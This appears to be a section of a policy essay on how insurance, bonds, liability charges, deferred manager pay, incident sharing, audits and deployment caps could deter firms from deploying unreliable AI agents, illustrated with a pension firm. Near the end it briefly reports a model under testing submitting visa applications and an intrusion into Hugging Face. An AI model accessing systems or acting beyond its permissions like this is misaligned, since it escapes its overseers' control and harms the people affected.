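An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, so it can be careless in the same way as the pension firm. If the fair premium is $315,000 and an insurer with little capital charges $200,000, that insurer wins customers for fifteen years before anyone knows its price was too low. Meanwhile, a sound insurer has to match the price or lose business.

Something like this seems to have happened in the United States before the mid-1980s, when liability insurance suddenly became expensive and hard to buy. In *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, Harrington and Danzon (1994) tested two explanations for the earlier low prices. Some insurers may have underestimated future claims and won the customers whose risks they had misjudged. Or they may have knowingly charged too little, because they had little of their own money to lose. In either case, the insurers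 that charged least should later have had to raise their forecasts of claims the most. The evidence from insurers' revised forecasts and premium growth fitted the second explanation but not the first. Harrington, Danzon and another colleague were less definite in *Crises in medical malpractice insurance* (2014), which described both as possible reasons why some liability insurers cut prices too far.

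The market for pollution insurance failed even though the government tried to create demand for it. Two American laws of 1976 and 1980 required firms that handled hazardous waste to prove they could pay for damage. The rules for treatment and disposal sites set the amount at $3 million for each case of gradual pollution and $6 million a year. According to Katzman, at least a dozen insurers sold cover for gradual pollution by 1983, and more than 40 had joined a pool to share the risk. By the end of 1984 about eight insurers were left in the world, and only two of them would insure chemical plants or similarly dangerous sites. By the summer of 1986 only one insurer was left.

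Premiums in 1983 were about a third of what insurers later expected to pay out. Large losses on satellites and oil rigs also hurt insurers, as did falling interest rates, which reduced the investment income they had counted on. Courts added to the uncertainty by making insurers pay to clean up a customer's own land, which the policies were not meant to cover, and by treating gradual pollution as "sudden" to get around an exclusion. Under joint and several liability, a court could also make one company pay for damage that others had helped cause, and an insurer could inspect its own customer but not the other companies that might be sued with it.

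Katzman gives two reasons why insurers did not simply triple their prices. First, in experiments, insurers asked for much more than the expected loss when a risk was small and hard to estimate, while firms offered less than the expected loss. Second, if an insurer can't tell safe firms from dangerous ones, a higher average price drives the safe ones away, as in Akerlof's market for lemons. Congress twice postponed the insurance requirement because firms couldn't buy the cover.

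This history is a reason not to rely on insurance for AI agents, where insurers have few past claims to learn from and courts have barely begun to divide blame between developers and deployers. Insurance could still help, because requiring an insurer to hold enough capital is easier for regulators than supervising thousands of firms that use agents. But a law that made every deployer buy cover would probably be hardest on careful small firms, which can't self-insure and would pay premiums based partly on their careless rivals' losses. If insurers then left the market, these firms would have to close or wait for lawmakers to suspend the law.

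### Bonds for oil wells

The Texas insurance rule of 2001 applied to environmental damage that oil producers couldn't pay for. One way to provide such cover is a bond, whose issuer pays if the producer doesn't and can then try to recover the money from the producer. According to the American Economic Association, premiums in Texas depended on a producer's ability to pay for damage and on its safety record, so a thinly funded producer with a bad record had to pay more before any of its wells leaked.

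In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the state's administrative records to measure how the rule affected producers of different sizes. Small firms produced less, and their environmental results improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The production that disappeared altogether had been expensive and may have done society more harm than good.

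In this case, competition moved oil production from riskier firms to safer ones before the harm occurred. The rule achieved this just by making sure the responsible firm could pay for the harm. This is better evidence that an early charge can work than any of the theoretical arguments.

Pension agents would be harder to cover. An issuer can count a company's wells and estimate the cost of plugging each one, but it would have to guess how many records an agent had miscalculated. The bond would also have to last until the errors surfaced. Fifteen years of cover on a $10 million bond would cost $7.5 million for a start-up paying 5% a year and $1.5 million for an established company paying 1%. A careful start-up could lower its rate by showing the issuer its safeguards, though probably not to the rate paid by a firm with plenty of assets.

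*Limited Liability and the Known Unknown* (Simkovic, 2018) proposes making firms pay for limited liability, at first at similar rates, so that nobody has to measure the risk beforehand. Simkovic observes that people inside an industry usually learn of a danger before regulators do. Many tobacco company scientists, for example, believed by the 1950s that smoking was harmful, yet in 1999 the industry still publicly denied that anyone had proved it. Firms that thought their work was safe would give up the protection to avoid the charge, while those that knew of a danger would pay. Regulators would learn from these choices which industries to investigate, and could raise the charge where most firms had chosen to pay it.

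The proposal would work best against managers who know they are taking a risk. A firm that wrongly believes in its agent would give up its protection to avoid the charge. Simkovic acknowledges that the choice also depends on how wealthy and cautious the investors are. The founders of a careful pension start-up might well pay the charge to avoid risking their houses, and so look as dangerous as the careless firm. He still prefers this to requiring every firm to hold a minimum amount of assets, because that keeps small competitors out.

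### Paying managers later

A charge on the firm may not influence managers who expect to leave before it falls due. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, designed contracts for fund managers who can secretly take on tail risk. In their model, investors judge a manager's skill by her returns and give her more money if they think she is good. She can look more skilled than she is by selling insurance against disasters, much like Foster and Young's imagined manager.

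She is more likely to do this if she is impatient, if her skill would let her manage a much larger fund, or if skilled managers earn high returns for the risk they take. In those cases a few good results bring in a lot of money. Managers who looked promising and then had disappointing returns are especially tempted. A common hedge fund contract, which pays a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak, removes the temptation if the fund's size doesn't depend on its results. It generally fails if investors add money after good years.

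Makarov and Plantin propose postponing the manager's pay to a date that shifts with her cumulative performance. This relies on her true skill showing in the long run, so that gambling can fool investors only for a time. The promised amount also grows, so that she never does better by leaving. Foster and Young were more pessimistic about such contracts, but they wanted to keep out managers with no skill at all, while Makarov and Plantin aim to stop a manager from gambling.

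For the pension firm, such a contract would make part of a late loss fall on the person who decided to skip the checks. It would be expensive, because at a discount rate of 8%, a bonus paid after fifteen years would have to be about $3.2 million to be worth as much to the manager as $1 million today. A large company could promise such a bonus more credibly than a start-up that might not exist by then. Profits would be a poor guide to when to pay, because the careless firm's profits look excellent until the errors surface. It would make more sense to release the bonus as people recalculated samples of the work she was responsible for. Even then, the contract would not deter a manager who was sure that her agent made no mistakes.

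### Finding failures sooner

Most of these difficulties would shrink if the errors surfaced within a year or two. One way to achieve that is for firms to tell each other what they find. Suppose 20 pension firms use the same base model, which gets one record in 10,000 wrong. If each firm recalculates 500 records a year, it will find an error about once every 20 years, but together the firms will find about one a year. If they share each one, every firm can search its own records for the same mistake.

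But each firm pays for its own checks, while its competitors get most of the benefit. Catalini and colleagues treat checking as a public good for this reason, and show that firms will do too little of it when they bear only part of the social cost of failures. Reporting errors can also make a careful firm look bad. If it recalculates ten times as many records as a careless firm, it will report roughly ten times as many errors, even if their agents are identical. To compare the firms, employers would need to know how many records each had checked.

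The US government has started with AI developers. In October 2026, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, and this prompted the task force's first action (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Someone had noticed those applications, but companies cannot report errors that nobody has found, so the rule does not address them.

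Outside audits are meant to find such errors. On December 3, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by December 31. They are also to announce a plan for technical safety controls by that date. By January 31, 2027, they should have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

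The agreement's purpose is also narrower than "model safety" suggests. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." The intrusion into Hugging Face was a failure of this kind, and people discovered it quickly. None of the six has promised to look for mistakes that take years to surface in a customer's records, and deployers such as the pension firms are not part of the agreement.

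A good audit would make it more likely that buyers can tell reliable agents from unreliable ones. But the auditor needs some independence from the company that pays it, and New Century failed even though it had an auditor. Cost is also a problem for small firms. A $300,000 audit is trivial for OpenAI, but would take 15% of the annual revenue of a start-up whose only client pays $2 million a year. Several small firms that use the same base model could share the cost of auditing it, and pay separately only for a check of their own instructions and records.

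Firms can also limit how much work an agent does until they know more about it. Catalini and colleagues propose a cap on deployment,

L ≤ X/((1 − τ)(1 − s)),

where *X* is the amount of undetected bad work that society is willing to accept. Suppose a regulator tolerates 50 wrong pensions a year and 1% of unchecked records are wrong. A firm that checks half its records may process 10,000 of them a year, and one that checks 90% may process 50,000. Careful firms could therefore grow faster than careless ones, the reverse of what happens when customers choose by price.

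The cap depends on someone knowing the 1%, which for a new agent means recalculating records by hand. A trial period can't replace that work, because a firm that tried its agent on 5% of its members for two years would miss a fault that takes fifteen years to surface. A firm that limited its agent this way would also lose clients to rivals that did not. Applying the limit to every firm would prevent this, but a careful start-up might then run out of money before it was allowed enough clients to cover its costs.
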